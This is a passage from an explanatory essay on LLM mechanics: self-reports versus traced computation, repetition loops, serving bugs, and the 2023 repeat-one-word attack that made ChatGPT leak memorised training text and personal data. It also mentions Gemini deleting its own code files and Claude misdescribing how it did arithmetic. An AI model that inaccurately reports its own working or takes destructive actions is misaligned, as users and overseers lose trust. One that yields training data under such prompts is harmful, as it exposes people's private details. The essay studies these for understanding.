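Asking the model how it reached its answer may not settle the question. Anthropic tested that kind of self-report on a simpler sum, 36 + 59. Its researchers traced the features active in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it worked out the answer, and found two calculations running in parallel (*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, March 2025). One estimates the rough size of the answer, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get about 92. The other works out only the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

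When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as taught in schools. The researchers found no sign of these steps among the features they traced.

The researchers also checked that the last-digit features affect the output. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in other kinds of text, such as academic citations where the model has to calculate a journal's year of publication from its volume number. In one citation, the model predicted 1995. When they replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, it predicted 1998, as expected from the table of last digits.

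Kantamneni and Tegmark propose another method for the three models they studied, which also differs from carrying. In what they call the Clock algorithm, a model adds two numbers by combining their angles, much as turning a clock hand by six hours and then by nine adds the hours. In the simplest case, a model that holds the cosine and sine of each angle can find the cosine of their sum from the identity

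cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

On a clock with ten hours, 6 plus 9 brings the hand to 5, which is the last digit of 95.

Anthropic suggests that Claude's account differs from its calculation because it learned the two separately. It learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, which describe carrying. It learned to add by being trained to predict the right number, with no instructions about the method. On this view, Claude's account is not a lie, because Claude does not know how it really did the sum.

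The two accounts lead to different expectations about mistakes. If Claude carried the 1, we would expect it to forget now and then and answer 85, but 105 would be unlikely. An error in the rough estimate could make the answer ten too high as easily as ten too low. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so Anthropic can't rule out that Claude also does some carrying.

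This matters for the decimal error because chatbots readily justify saying that 9.11 is larger. When the explanation follows the answer, as in the replies Xie collected, it cannot have caused the answer. Qwen wrote its working first, so it predicted the answer from text that included its claim that 11 is greater than 8. That explains why it ended with 9.11, but not why it applied a whole-number rule to decimals.

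## Repetition loops and faults in the decoding software

Because a language model continues its own text, it can get stuck in a loop and write the same phrase repeatedly until the software cuts it off. Users readily call a looping chatbot obsessed or distressed. They make a similar mistake when a fault in the software that runs a model changes its replies, and they conclude that the chatbot has become lazy or stupid.

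### Why a loop is hard to leave

Suppose a model has just repeated a sentence. At a temperature of 1 it has a 98% chance of repeating the sentence again and a 2% chance of moving on, and these chances stay the same. The loop then lasts 1/0.02 = 50 cycles on average. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles the gap between the two scores, which squares the ratio of the probabilities from 49 to 1 to 2,401 to 1. In general,

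expected cycles = 1 + 49^(1/T)

| Temperature | Chance of leaving in each cycle | Expected length of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 8 cycles |
| 1 | 2% | 50 cycles |
| 0.8 | 0.77% | 131 cycles |
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 2,402 cycles |
| Greedy decoding | 0% | Never ends |

Under greedy decoding, the model repeats the sentence until it reaches the limit on the length of a reply.

Real loops are often worse than this, because the chance of leaving shrinks as the copies pile up. If it started at 2% and halved with every repetition, the chances would add up to about 4%, and the model would have a 96% chance of never leaving, even at a temperature of 1. A person who notices they are repeating themselves becomes more likely to stop, so describing the chatbot as a person leads us to expect the opposite of what happens.

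### Early measurements

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens. They counted a passage as stuck if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. Greedy decoding got stuck in 73.66% of passages, compared with 0.28% of human-written continuations. Sampling tokens directly from the model's probabilities reduced the rate to 0.22%, but the text drifted into nonsense, such as the quotation "Lunch, marge." in a sample about unicorns in the Andes.

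They also found that the probability of a phrase rose with each repetition. This held for nearly all the phrases they tried, including random ones, so the loops can't depend on the phrase meaning something to the character.

Holtzman and colleagues explain the poor quality of the most probable text by pointing out that people don't write that way. The model gave the average token a probability of about two thirds (a geometric mean) in the greedy passages, compared with about 8% in human text. They suggest that speakers avoid stating the obvious, whereas a model that predicts one word at a time has no rule against it. Their remedy, nucleus sampling, draws each token from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 95%. With this method, 0.36% of passages got stuck in repetition loops.

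Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how repetition raises token probabilities. Given "I love oranges. I love", for example, a model should give "oranges" a higher probability than it would after "I love" alone. They trained a model of about GPT-2 Large's size on Wikipedia text, fed it sentences repeated up to 100 times and recorded the probability of each token. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens. The probabilities kept rising with further copies and then levelled off. They rose fastest in sentences that already had a high probability, which is the kind greedy decoding produces.

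Only 0.02% of the sentences in the Wikipedia text repeat the one before, so the model can't have learned to loop by imitating loops. Xu and colleagues suspect that it learned a shortcut of copying whatever followed the same words last time. This works well for names and set phrases, which recur throughout an article. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) support a version of this explanation in *Repetition In Repetition Out*. They found that looping correlated strongly with the amount of repetition in training data, and that it fell sharply when they stopped models from attending to some of the repeated words during training. Both findings can hold because a text can repeat many words without repeating any sentence immediately. A prompt made of one repeated word can also start the copying.

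### Loops in reasoning models

Looping became rarer as models grew and their training data improved, then returned with reasoning models. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open reasoning models problems from a mathematics contest for American high-school students and collected 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same run of 30 tokens at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of answers and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker-3, a small model trained to imitate the answers of the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30%, while QwQ-32B looped in 4%. A model that imitated QwQ-32B perfectly would have looped just as rarely, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning.

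One of their explanations is a kind of "risk aversion". Suppose the teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. Restating is easy to learn, but the right step differs from problem to problem, and the student can't tell it from n − 1 other plausible steps. If a fraction p of the teacher's choices are the easy one, the best the student can do is to assign

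P(easy step) = p and P(each hard step) = (1 − p)/n

If the easy step has probability 0.3 and five hard steps split the rest equally, each hard step gets 0.14. Greedy decoding then picks the easy step, although the teacher usually made progress. Three plausible hard steps are enough for this to happen. Here "risk aversion" describes how probability is divided among options that the model can't tell apart, rather than a trait of the character.

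To test this, Pipis and colleagues trained small models to get from a start point to a goal through a junction with five branches, using example routes that sometimes went back to the start. Under greedy decoding, the models went back and forth between the start and the junction and reached the goal 5% of the time, less than the 20% expected from guessing. In a variant whose examples also explored wrong branches, a temperature of 1 raised accuracy to about 72%, but the routes were still 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's. Raising the temperature therefore gets the model out of a loop but doesn't correct the errors in what it learned.

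A second experiment removed the difficulty and had the training examples choose branches evenly. Small errors in the learned probabilities made the model favour one branch slightly, and its preferred branch stayed the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. Greedy decoding turned this slight preference into a loop. The loop resembles a real answer in which OpenThinker-3 reached a contradiction, started again, and reached the same contradiction by making the same mistake. After Taehyun Kim pointed out an error in how Pipis and colleagues had trained the small models, they retrained them and revised some figures, but their main conclusions stood. They acknowledge that the maze leaves out much of what happens in a real reasoning model.

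Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, tried to provoke loops with 700 problems, including square roots to many decimal places, the Tower of Hanoi and logical paradoxes. Models often got stuck repeating digits whether or not they had been trained to reason. Base and instruction-trained models repeated whole statements in 0% to 2.9% of problems, compared with 4% to 45% for open reasoning models. Larger models also looped, with overall rates of 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with reasoning switched on.

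The statement loops began before any text repeated. Duan and colleagues grouped a model's sentences by its internal activity and found it cycling through the same few groups while the wording still varied. At this stage, words such as "But" and "Wait" became frequent, and the model attended to them unusually strongly. Once the text began to repeat, the model's uncertainty about the next token dropped almost to zero, and it attended mostly to recent tokens, which were all copies. A reader could fairly call the first stage indecision, since the model keeps raising and dropping the same objections. The agent description explains much less of the second stage, because a system with any goal would do something else.

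Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. Part of the disagreement comes from what each group compared. In one family of DeepSeek models distilled onto Qwen, Duan and colleagues' looping rate falls from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion, much as Pipis and colleagues would predict. In the Qwen3 family, the rate stays between 27% and 31% at every size. Larger models therefore seem to loop less in some families, but differences in training can easily outweigh the effect of size.

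More recent models still loop occasionally. In a bug report titled *are" you chewing my tokens?*, a user of the coding tool Cursor describes Claude Opus 4.6 filling about 1,000 tokens of its reasoning with the word "are". The reply calls this a known problem, previously seen with models from DeepSeek and OpenAI, and recommends stopping the request and running it again. Rerunning can help because the new attempt samples different tokens and may not enter the loop.

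### Gemini's self-reproach

In the summer of 2025, users of Google's Gemini posted screenshots of the chatbot berating itself over failed coding tasks. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* covers reports from June to early August. In the best-known case, Gemini expressed cautious optimism about fixing a bug, then failed repeatedly. It called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species, the planet and ever larger collections of universes. According to PC Gamer, it finished by writing "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

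On 7 August Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, called this an "annoying infinite looping bug" and added that Gemini was "not having that bad of a day". Digital Watch's *Google works to curb Gemini’s endless self-criticism*, citing Ars Technica, reports that the problem affected less than 1% of Gemini's traffic and that Google had already released updates. Anthropic's paper on persona selection cites Gemini's distress over coding, and its panic while playing Pokémon, as evidence for a human-like character that draws on the people in the model's training text. It argues that some of these outbursts probably come from predicting how a person would feel in that position, because they make the model worse at its task.

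The two accounts explain different parts of the transcript. A loop would produce the 86 identical sentences, and no plausible mood would explain repeating the same four words 86 times. But the insults before them varied, and a loop does not explain why Gemini wrote about disgrace rather than, say, offering to try again. The same copying mechanism may still have helped to produce those insults. Each began with "I am a disgrace to", so every copy would have made that opening more probable while leaving the ending free. Once Gemini had no larger thing to name, only the opening would have been left to copy. Checking this would require the probabilities Gemini computed, which Google has not published.

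In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) give the best evidence that Gemini's self-reproach is more than a repetition loop. They gave models tasks such as impossible number puzzles and rejected every answer, often with a neutral "No, that's not right. Try again." Another language model scored the replies for distress from 0 to 10. They sampled all replies at a temperature of 1, where loops are much rarer than under greedy decoding. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, scored 5 or more in over 70% of its eight-turn conversations. Models from outside Google scored that high less than 1% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash also spiralled into self-criticism, using words such as "unacceptable" and "inexcusable", but its replies stayed coherent.

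Soligo and colleagues then traced Gemma's distress to its post-training. They gave base and chat versions of three model families the same unfinished replies to continue. The base models behaved alike, but post-training made Gemma more distressed and Qwen and OLMo less so. From neutral openings, the chat version of Gemma became highly frustrated in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for its base model and none for the chat versions of Qwen and OLMo. Further training on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies to number puzzles cut Gemma's high-distress replies from 35% to 0.3%, and also reduced distress on other kinds of question. This fits the character description, under which we would expect a trait to appear across tasks and a little training on one task to remove it from the others. The comparison also suggests that human text is only part of the source of the distress, since all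 three base models learned from it but only Gemma's post-training amplified the distress. Nobody outside Google can run the same comparison on Gemini, because its base model is not public.

Other reports show self-reproach without a loop. In June, Gemini called itself a fool that no one could trust, then deleted the code files it had created, according to Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a failure*. When researchers questioned Gemini as a therapist might question a patient, it compared its training to a childhood with strict parents, according to *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025). No prompt had described Gemini as traumatised or ashamed, but therapy questions encourage a story of that kind, so this is weaker evidence than Gemma's replies to puzzles. Android Authority's *Google says a fix for Gemini's shame spiral is on its way* (2025) reports that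 the chatbot, when asked, denies having feelings and blames a bug. That doesn't settle the matter either, because we would expect this answer from an assistant trained to talk that way.

An experimenter with access to Gemini could test the accounts against each other by restarting the Reddit conversation just before the first insult and generating many replies at several temperatures. If the self-reproach comes from a loop, raising the temperature should remove most of it. If it comes from a trait, the exact repeats should disappear but the self-reproach should remain. The experimenter could also let the conversation reach ten copies of "I am a disgrace", then replace each copy with a bland sentence, such as "The file is in the folder". If the bland sentence repeats just as persistently, the emotion does not help keep the loop going. Reassurance is another test, because it should calm a distressed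 character but have no effect on a copying mechanism. Soligo and colleagues tried this on Gemma, for example by telling it that it was naturally calm. Its average distress score fell from 4.3 to 2, though 10.5% of replies still scored 5 or more. They did not compare this with the effect of an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

On present evidence, Kilpatrick's explanation fits the end of the transcript and Anthropic's fits the beginning. A fix that only penalised repeated phrases would have stopped Gemini from writing the sentence 86 times, but Gemini could still have told a user that it was a disgrace to all possible universes.

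### Three bugs in the software serving Claude

In August 2025 many users complained that Claude had become worse, particularly at programming. Some suspected that Anthropic was secretly running a cheaper version of the model when demand was high. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand or server load and traced the decline to three overlapping bugs.

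The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. It affected under 1% of requests when it began on 5 August. A routine change in how Anthropic balanced traffic then increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so a few users consistently got worse responses while others noticed nothing, which made the complaints look contradictory.

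The second bug came from a misconfiguration on some servers, which occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Users who wrote in English could find Thai or Chinese characters in a reply, or an obvious syntax error in a piece of code. The third bug was in the step that picks out the most probable tokens before the random draw. To save time, the software used an approximate method, and a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, sometimes made this method return the wrong tokens, so the most probable token could be missing from the list. The fault was hard to reproduce because it depended on details such as which other operations ran beforehand.

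All three bugs left the weights unchanged. A user who blamed the bad code on laziness had revised their view of the chatbot's motives, as Dennett said people do when a prediction fails. The user could roughly predict more bad code from that explanation, but not Thai characters in an English sentence or a good answer to a colleague who asked the same question. Predicting both would have taken knowledge of which server had handled the request, which no user could see. Anthropic's tests missed the problem for weeks, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still finishes the task.

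### Different answers at temperature zero

Even without a bug, the software can give different replies to the same input at a temperature of 0. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting. They got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

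The differences start with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because 0.1 is too small to register beside 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. He found that the main cause was the number of users' requests a server processes together, which affects the order of the arithmetic. Many engineers had blamed parallel chips that finish their work in an unpredictable order. The reply therefore depends slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment. When he rewrote the calculations so that the number of requests no longer mattered, all 1,000 replies were identical, though they took longer to produce.

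Rounding matters only where two tokens have almost the same score, as may have happened when the older GPT-3 model switched between "robot" and "banana". The chatbot gave two different replies about where Feynman was born because the two phrases had such close scores that other people's traffic determined which one it produced. Queens is also part of New York City, so the difference is not evidence that the chatbot changed its mind. When judging a description of the chatbot, this kind of variation should be treated like variation from the random draw.

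### Reasoning that stops at 516 tokens

The blog post *GPT-5.5's reasoning gets stuck at 516 tokens* summarises a developer's report from late June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 often stopped reasoning after exactly 516 tokens when used through Codex, the company's coding tool. The developer searched 390,195 responses from several models and found 3,363 that stopped at 516. The post gives a share of 44.0% for GPT-5.5, 19.8% for GPT-5.4 and 0.34% for GPT-5.2, but doesn't specify what the 44.0% is a share of. It could be a share of all GPT-5.5 responses only if GPT-5.5 produced fewer than about 7,700 of the 390,195.

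Another user ran one hard problem ten times. Four attempts stopped at exactly 516 tokens and gave wrong answers, while the other six used 6,000 to 8,000 tokens and gave correct ones. Ten runs is a small sample, but four identical counts are very unlikely if the model itself determines when its reasoning ends.

Users also noticed clusters at 1,034 and 1,552 tokens. The three counts are exactly 518 apart, and each is just above a multiple of 512, which suggests a limit that rises in fixed steps. Commenters guessed that the system judges how hard a task is and allots reasoning accordingly. Adding "THIS IS HARD" to the prompt reportedly restored normal reasoning. That fits the guess, but a conscientious assistant would also work harder when told a task is hard. Testing an irrelevant sentence of similar length would have been a useful control. The exact count is better evidence of a limit, because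 an assistant that underestimates problems would stop early at many different lengths. The developer did not claim to have proved that OpenAI cuts the reasoning short, and OpenAI had given no explanation when the post appeared.

### Answers that come twice

A different fault appears in a thread called *Regression* on OpenAI's developer forum, where users reported that ChatGPT apps and GPT-5.5 sometimes gave the same answer twice in one reply. One developer ran an identical opening prompt 30 times on each of three models. GPT-5.5 repeated its whole answer in 20 runs and part of it in six more, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never repeated theirs. OpenAI billed roughly 130 to 258 output tokens for the doubled openings, instead of 77 to 93. The model must therefore have generated the second copy, which rules out a fault in how the app displayed the reply.

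With a system instruction to output the reply exactly once, 10 of 15 replies doubled, compared with 8 of 15 without it. Asking in the user's message for the opening to be written once reduced exact doubling to 1 of 15, though 5 more replies repeated themselves in part. An assistant that understood the instruction and meant to follow it should have responded to both requests. Lowering the reasoning effort cut exact doubling from 18 of 30 replies to 9.

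The developer blamed a fault in OpenAI's servers. The billing figures can't confirm that, because the bill would be the same if the model itself had learned to repeat an answer. Others in the thread suggested clearing browser data or opening a support ticket, and a moderator referred the thread to OpenAI's team, but nobody gave a cause. Another user there described an app that sent the same message over and over, whatever people said, until someone deleted the conversation history. In that case, the model may have been copying its earlier messages, which the deletion removed.

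## What happens when a chat model repeats one word many times

Nobody asked for the loops in the previous section, but a user can also ask for repetition. In 2023 researchers found that when ChatGPT was told to repeat one word indefinitely, it repeated the word for a while, then wrote unrelated text. Some of that text was copied exactly from documents in its training data.

### The 2023 finding

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues studied gpt-3.5-turbo, the model that then powered ChatGPT. They counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched a nine-terabyte collection of public web text. This standard is strict, because when they compared recent news articles with older datasets, they found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens, excluding direct quotations.

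Most of what ChatGPT wrote after it stopped repeating was nonsense, but $200 worth of queries yielded more than 10,000 different memorised passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. The researchers checked 15,000 outputs for personal details and found that 16.9% contained some copied from the training data. These counts are probably low, because the researchers compared outputs with a collection of web text that was only a stand-in for OpenAI's private training data. In a sample of 494 outputs, they found 70 in the collection and 150 through a manual web search. Under ordinary prompting, ChatGPT had seemed to memorise almost nothing. After it diverged, the researchers' term for abandoning the repetition, it copied training text about 150 times as often.

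Nasr and colleagues discovered the flaw in July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. They did not find it in any other commercial model they tested. In December, 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’* reported that ChatGPT now flagged such requests as violations of its terms of service.

ChatGPT diverged, for example by reciting a web page, only when the tokenizer encoded the repeated word as a single token. With longer words, it either kept repeating or replied that continuing would not be productive, a reasonable reply for an assistant. Someone using the agent description might say that ChatGPT got bored, since a person told to say a word forever would also stop, but boredom would not explain why the number of tokens matters. Nasr and colleagues measured the difference in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model whose probabilities they could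 see. After about 250 repeats of a one-token word, the chance of another repeat fell rapidly from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% even after several thousand repeats.

Boredom shouldn't depend on how the tokenizer splits a word, so the difference between one-token and multi-token words is an abstraction leak. The result for multi-token words fits Xu and colleagues' finding that repeating a sentence makes further copies more likely. One-token words are the exception, and Nasr and colleagues said they could not explain why.

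### Why the first token gets so much attention

Other researchers later proposed an explanation that starts with how language models process ordinary text. Attention heads give a surprisingly large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) measured this in texts of 4,096 tokens and found that, at the last position, the first token often received more than half of the total attention in every layer except the bottom two. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

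Attending to the first token makes sense because a head's attention weights must sum to one. If a head responds to opening brackets and the text has none, its weight must still go somewhere, and it does the least harm on a token that contributes almost nothing. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token contributes little, since the values that heads copy from it are much smaller than those of other tokens. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, also treat these attention sinks as useful, and show that training text length, model depth and how developers pack documents together all influence them. However, *BOS Summary* (2026), a review of the research, mentions a recent argument that sinks carry information about the whole text and affect the output.

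The first token suits this role because of its position. Heads can't look ahead, so the first token can attend only to itself, while every later token can attend to it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that attention therefore never mixes information from other tokens into the first one. Which token comes first hardly matters. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that when each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary was placed first, 31,887 of them (99.65%) produced the extreme internal values typical of a sink.

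Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced how Llama 2 7B produces those values. In its first layer, the heads' queries and keys are arranged so that a token attends to almost any token other than itself. The first token has no others before it, so it attends to itself, which puts the result in a different region of the model's internal activity from the results for later tokens. A neuron in the next layer responds to that difference and adds very large numbers to the first token's list, and heads in later layers then attend to it heavily. This process detects a token that has had nothing different to attend to, whether or not that token comes first.

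### Why a run of identical tokens looks like a first token

At any position, an attention head outputs a weighted average of values copied from the tokens it can see:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ, where a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = 1

If the text consists of one token repeated n times, every position has the same value vector v in the first layer. The attention weights sum to 1, so the attention output is v × (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) = v, the same as for a single token. Position doesn't change this result, because these models use it to calculate the weights and don't add it to the values.

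A real prompt has some other tokens before the repeated word, but their influence fades as the run grows. As a simplified example, suppose that k earlier tokens each have an attention score d higher than each of the n repeated ones. Their combined share of the attention is

share = k·eᵈ / (k·eᵈ + n)

With five earlier tokens and a gap of 2, both invented, the share falls as follows:

| Copies of the repeated token | Share of attention left for the earlier tokens |
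|---|---|
| 10 | 78.7% |
| 100 | 27.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.6% |
| 4,000 | 0.9% |

Yona and colleagues prove a more general version of this. As the number of copies grows, the model's internal state at the last copy converges to the state it would have for that token alone. They observed this convergence in Llama 2's first attention layer after 500 copies. The heads there cannot distinguish a long run from the beginning of a text, so the neuron also fires for the repeated tokens, and the model ends up with hundreds of sinks instead of one. The number of copies needed ranged from 450 in Llama 1 to 4,000 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

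This would also explain why longer words are safe. If a word has two tokens, each copy of one can attend to copies of the other, so the average never settles on a single value. Yona and colleagues did not test this on ChatGPT, whose weights are private, but later work on other models supports it. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) argues that sinks form wherever attention fails to mix a token's value with different ones. When the researchers placed one different token in a run of identical ones in Pythia-1B, a small open model, that token and the one after it received visibly less attention than the rest.

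In Llama 2, different heads in the first layer handle different groups of tokens, so Yona and colleagues used this account to predict that some sequences of different tokens from the same group would also produce false sinks. They found such sequences, so a filter for repeated words would not catch every input that sets off the neuron. They did not measure how often these inputs make a model reveal training text.

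### Turning the neuron down

Yona and colleagues tested whether the neurons they had identified were responsible by setting the neurons' output to zero. In all four models they studied, the extreme values shrank for both the true first token and the repeated ones. They then designed a narrower change that leaves the first token's sink in place. It records the neuron's activity at the second token, where it should normally be low, and holds it at that level for every later position. In their printed example, a patched model kept repeating the word it had been given.

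The patch had little effect on the three models' scores on five standard benchmarks, which changed by between −1.83 and +0.97 percentage points. Yona and colleagues call these differences negligible, although Mistral 7B did slightly worse on all five benchmarks. They give no figure for how often the patch prevents divergence.

The evidence that false sinks cause the divergence is therefore fairly good, at least in these models. The evidence that they lead a model to reproduce memorised text is much weaker. Yona and colleagues say they don't know how this would happen, and their main example is a passage from Pythia-12B that paraphrases a web page in its training set. A paraphrase would not count as memorised text under Nasr and colleagues' 50-token standard. The mechanism also doesn't explain why some tokens in Llama 2 produced no sinks however often they were repeated.

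Nasr and colleagues had suggested a link between repetition and memorised text. Developers usually join many documents into one long training example, separated by a special token, and the model learns to ignore everything before that token. If a long run of one repeated token has the same effect, the model will start a new document, which is more likely to be a web page than an assistant's reply. In Llama 7B, the final-layer queries of repeated tokens became very similar to that of the token that marks the start of a text. But Llama 7B diverged without reproducing training data, so starting a new document can't fully explain the copying.

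Newer models may behave differently. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) found that design changes could greatly reduce the extreme values while barely affecting how much attention the first token receives. In one published experiment it cites, the largest value fell from 1,053 to 125, but the first token still received about 30% of the attention. Yona and colleagues' patch works by removing extreme values, so it might do less in a model where sinks don't depend on them.

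### What became of the assistant?

The character description predicts that a helpful assistant will repeat the word, stop politely or ask what the user wants, but the model can instead produce a page of somebody else's writing. In an appendix on "breaking character", Anthropic says that the Assistant persona seems to break down when this happens, and the underlying model goes back to producing plausible text in no particular assistant's voice.

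Anthropic gives a second example that involves no repetition. When a user sends Claude Opus 4.5 only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, which programmers use as a placeholder, the model replies with many lines of Python code. Anthropic's explanation is that the labels marking the speakers in a conversation can also appear inside a program that sends conversations to a chatbot. With a placeholder where the user's message should be, the whole input looks like part of such a program, so the model continues it. Claude Opus 5 similarly continued three hyphens as an unfinished document.

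These cases suggest that post-training changes how a base model usually behaves without removing its original behaviour, which can then reappear. A follow-up test by Nasr and colleagues gives this view some support. They took 1,000 passages that ChatGPT had already reproduced, gave it the beginning of each, and checked whether it supplied the exact next 50 tokens. It did so in only 3.5% of cases, while gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which is not trained to hold conversations, did so in 75%. ChatGPT's conversational training evidently made the memorised text harder to extract without erasing it.

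When a chat model stops responding like an assistant, the text it produces may still come from the data used to train it as one, rather than from the base model. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that open post-trained models readily reproduce examples from their post-training as well.

Post-training also affects text outside the assistant's replies. In one Anthropic experiment, a user's message says that a coin toss will decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and one that it avoids. The message stops just before the result, and the model completes it in the user's voice. In one example, the model assigned 88% probability to the outcome it preferred and 1% to the other. The preference persisted over many variants, while the base model typically gave each outcome about 50%. So the assistant's preferences can influence what the model writes for someone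 else. Anthropic concludes that post-trained models are not purely predictors of text, but it does not know how much in them is new. In one study it cites, under 1% of the features in a post-trained model were specific to that model.

Shanahan and colleagues' account of role play suggests a rival view, that the character was only ever a pattern in likely text, so nothing broke down and nothing resurfaced. After hundreds of copies of one word, the input no longer looks much like a conversation with an assistant, so the likely continuation is no longer an assistant's reply. This view has the advantage of explaining why Llama 1 and Llama 2 also diverge, even though Yona and colleagues tested them as base models, which had no assistant character.

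The pattern view has trouble explaining why one-token words and two-token words give different results. To a reader, a page filled with either is equally unlike a conversation, so an account based on what the text looks like should predict the same result for both. Someone who holds the view can correctly reply that "likely" means likely according to the model's own calculations, including false sinks, but then the view predicts nothing until someone has studied those calculations. The idea of a base model underneath has a similar weakness, because it describes what might come out when the assistant fails but not which words will make it fail. It is also misleading if taken literally, because post-training adjusts the same weights that pretraining produced, so there is no separate, untouched model to go back to.

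Researchers could learn more by tracking the assistant's traits during the repetition, not only in the text that follows. *As a Language Model* (2026) compares base and post-trained models with and without the chat template and finds that the template changes how a model refers to itself. It links this effect to a direction in the model's internal activity that experimenters can adjust. Measuring that direction at each copy of the word would show whether the assistant's traits fade gradually as the earlier conversation receives a smaller share of attention, or remain until the model stops repeating. Applying Yona and colleagues' patch to the same model would then show whether the false sinks remove them.

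## Meaningless strings that change what a model does

A word repeated thousands of times is only one kind of meaningless input that changes a chat model's behaviour. Automated searches have found strings that are meaningless to people but make models act against their training. Similar searches have found harmless strings, which are easier to learn from because researchers can compare each one with an ordinary request that has the same effect. Researchers have also used lists of numbers to pass one model's favourite animal on to another.

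### Garbled prompts that work like ordinary ones

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) took 100 ordinary requests, such as "Describe the star formation process", and collected 100 replies to each from Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model. For each request, a program then looked for a different string of tokens that made the same replies as likely as possible. Most of the strings it found are unreadable. The one for "Name two ways to aerate soil" contains "aerate soil" among scraps of other words.

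To measure how alike two prompts are, they compared the replies and ignored the wording. For an original prompt p and a substitute q, the measure is

d = average of [log P(reply | p) − log P(reply | q)], over replies to p

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero only if both prompts give every possible reply the same probability. The garbled string for star formation scored 4.4. GPT-4 was given the replies and asked to guess the prompt, and its guess, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", scored 16.3. With natural logarithms, a typical reply is about 80 times less probable after the garbled string than after the original, and about 12 million times less probable after GPT-4's question. Spread over a reply of 100 tokens, the gap is about 4.5% per token for the garbled string and 18% for GPT-4's question.

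The garbled string scored lower (better) than GPT-4's guess on 92% of the requests when the program started from that guess, and on 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens. The comparison favours the program, which optimised this score directly, whereas GPT-4's task was to write a sensible question. A low score means that the replies match closely, not that the string expresses the request better than a paraphrase does.

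Many of the strings also worked on models that the program had never used. Melamed and colleagues gave the 100 strings to 14 models, including Vicuna-7B, and had GPT-4 rate how well each reply answered the original request. Vicuna-7B's replies got the top rating for 71 strings, Gemini Pro's for 75, GPT-4's for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku's for 36. Within the Pythia family of open models, strings found with a large model worked well on smaller ones, but strings found with a small model worked less well on larger ones.

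In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched for garbled strings that a model would be likely to translate back into the original sentences. They used two small models for the search, then tested these and five others on plainly worded questions about the garbled passages. Some passages described things that don't exist, so a model couldn't answer from memory, and others were easy arithmetic problems. As a control, they shuffled the words of each passage and inserted exclamation marks.

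| Passages | Models | Ordinary text | Shuffled words | Garbled string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Two used in the search | 93% | 48% | 90% |
| Invented facts | Five others | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Arithmetic | Two used in the search | 74% | 16% | 31% |
| Arithmetic | Five others | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The five other models did better on garbled arithmetic than the two used in the search, probably because they include stronger models such as GPT-4o. The garbled strings beat the shuffled words in every row, so the search added something that keywords alone lack. But the garbled strings still lost much of the information in the arithmetic problems, where it matters what each number refers to.

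### Does a garbled prompt mean anything to the model?

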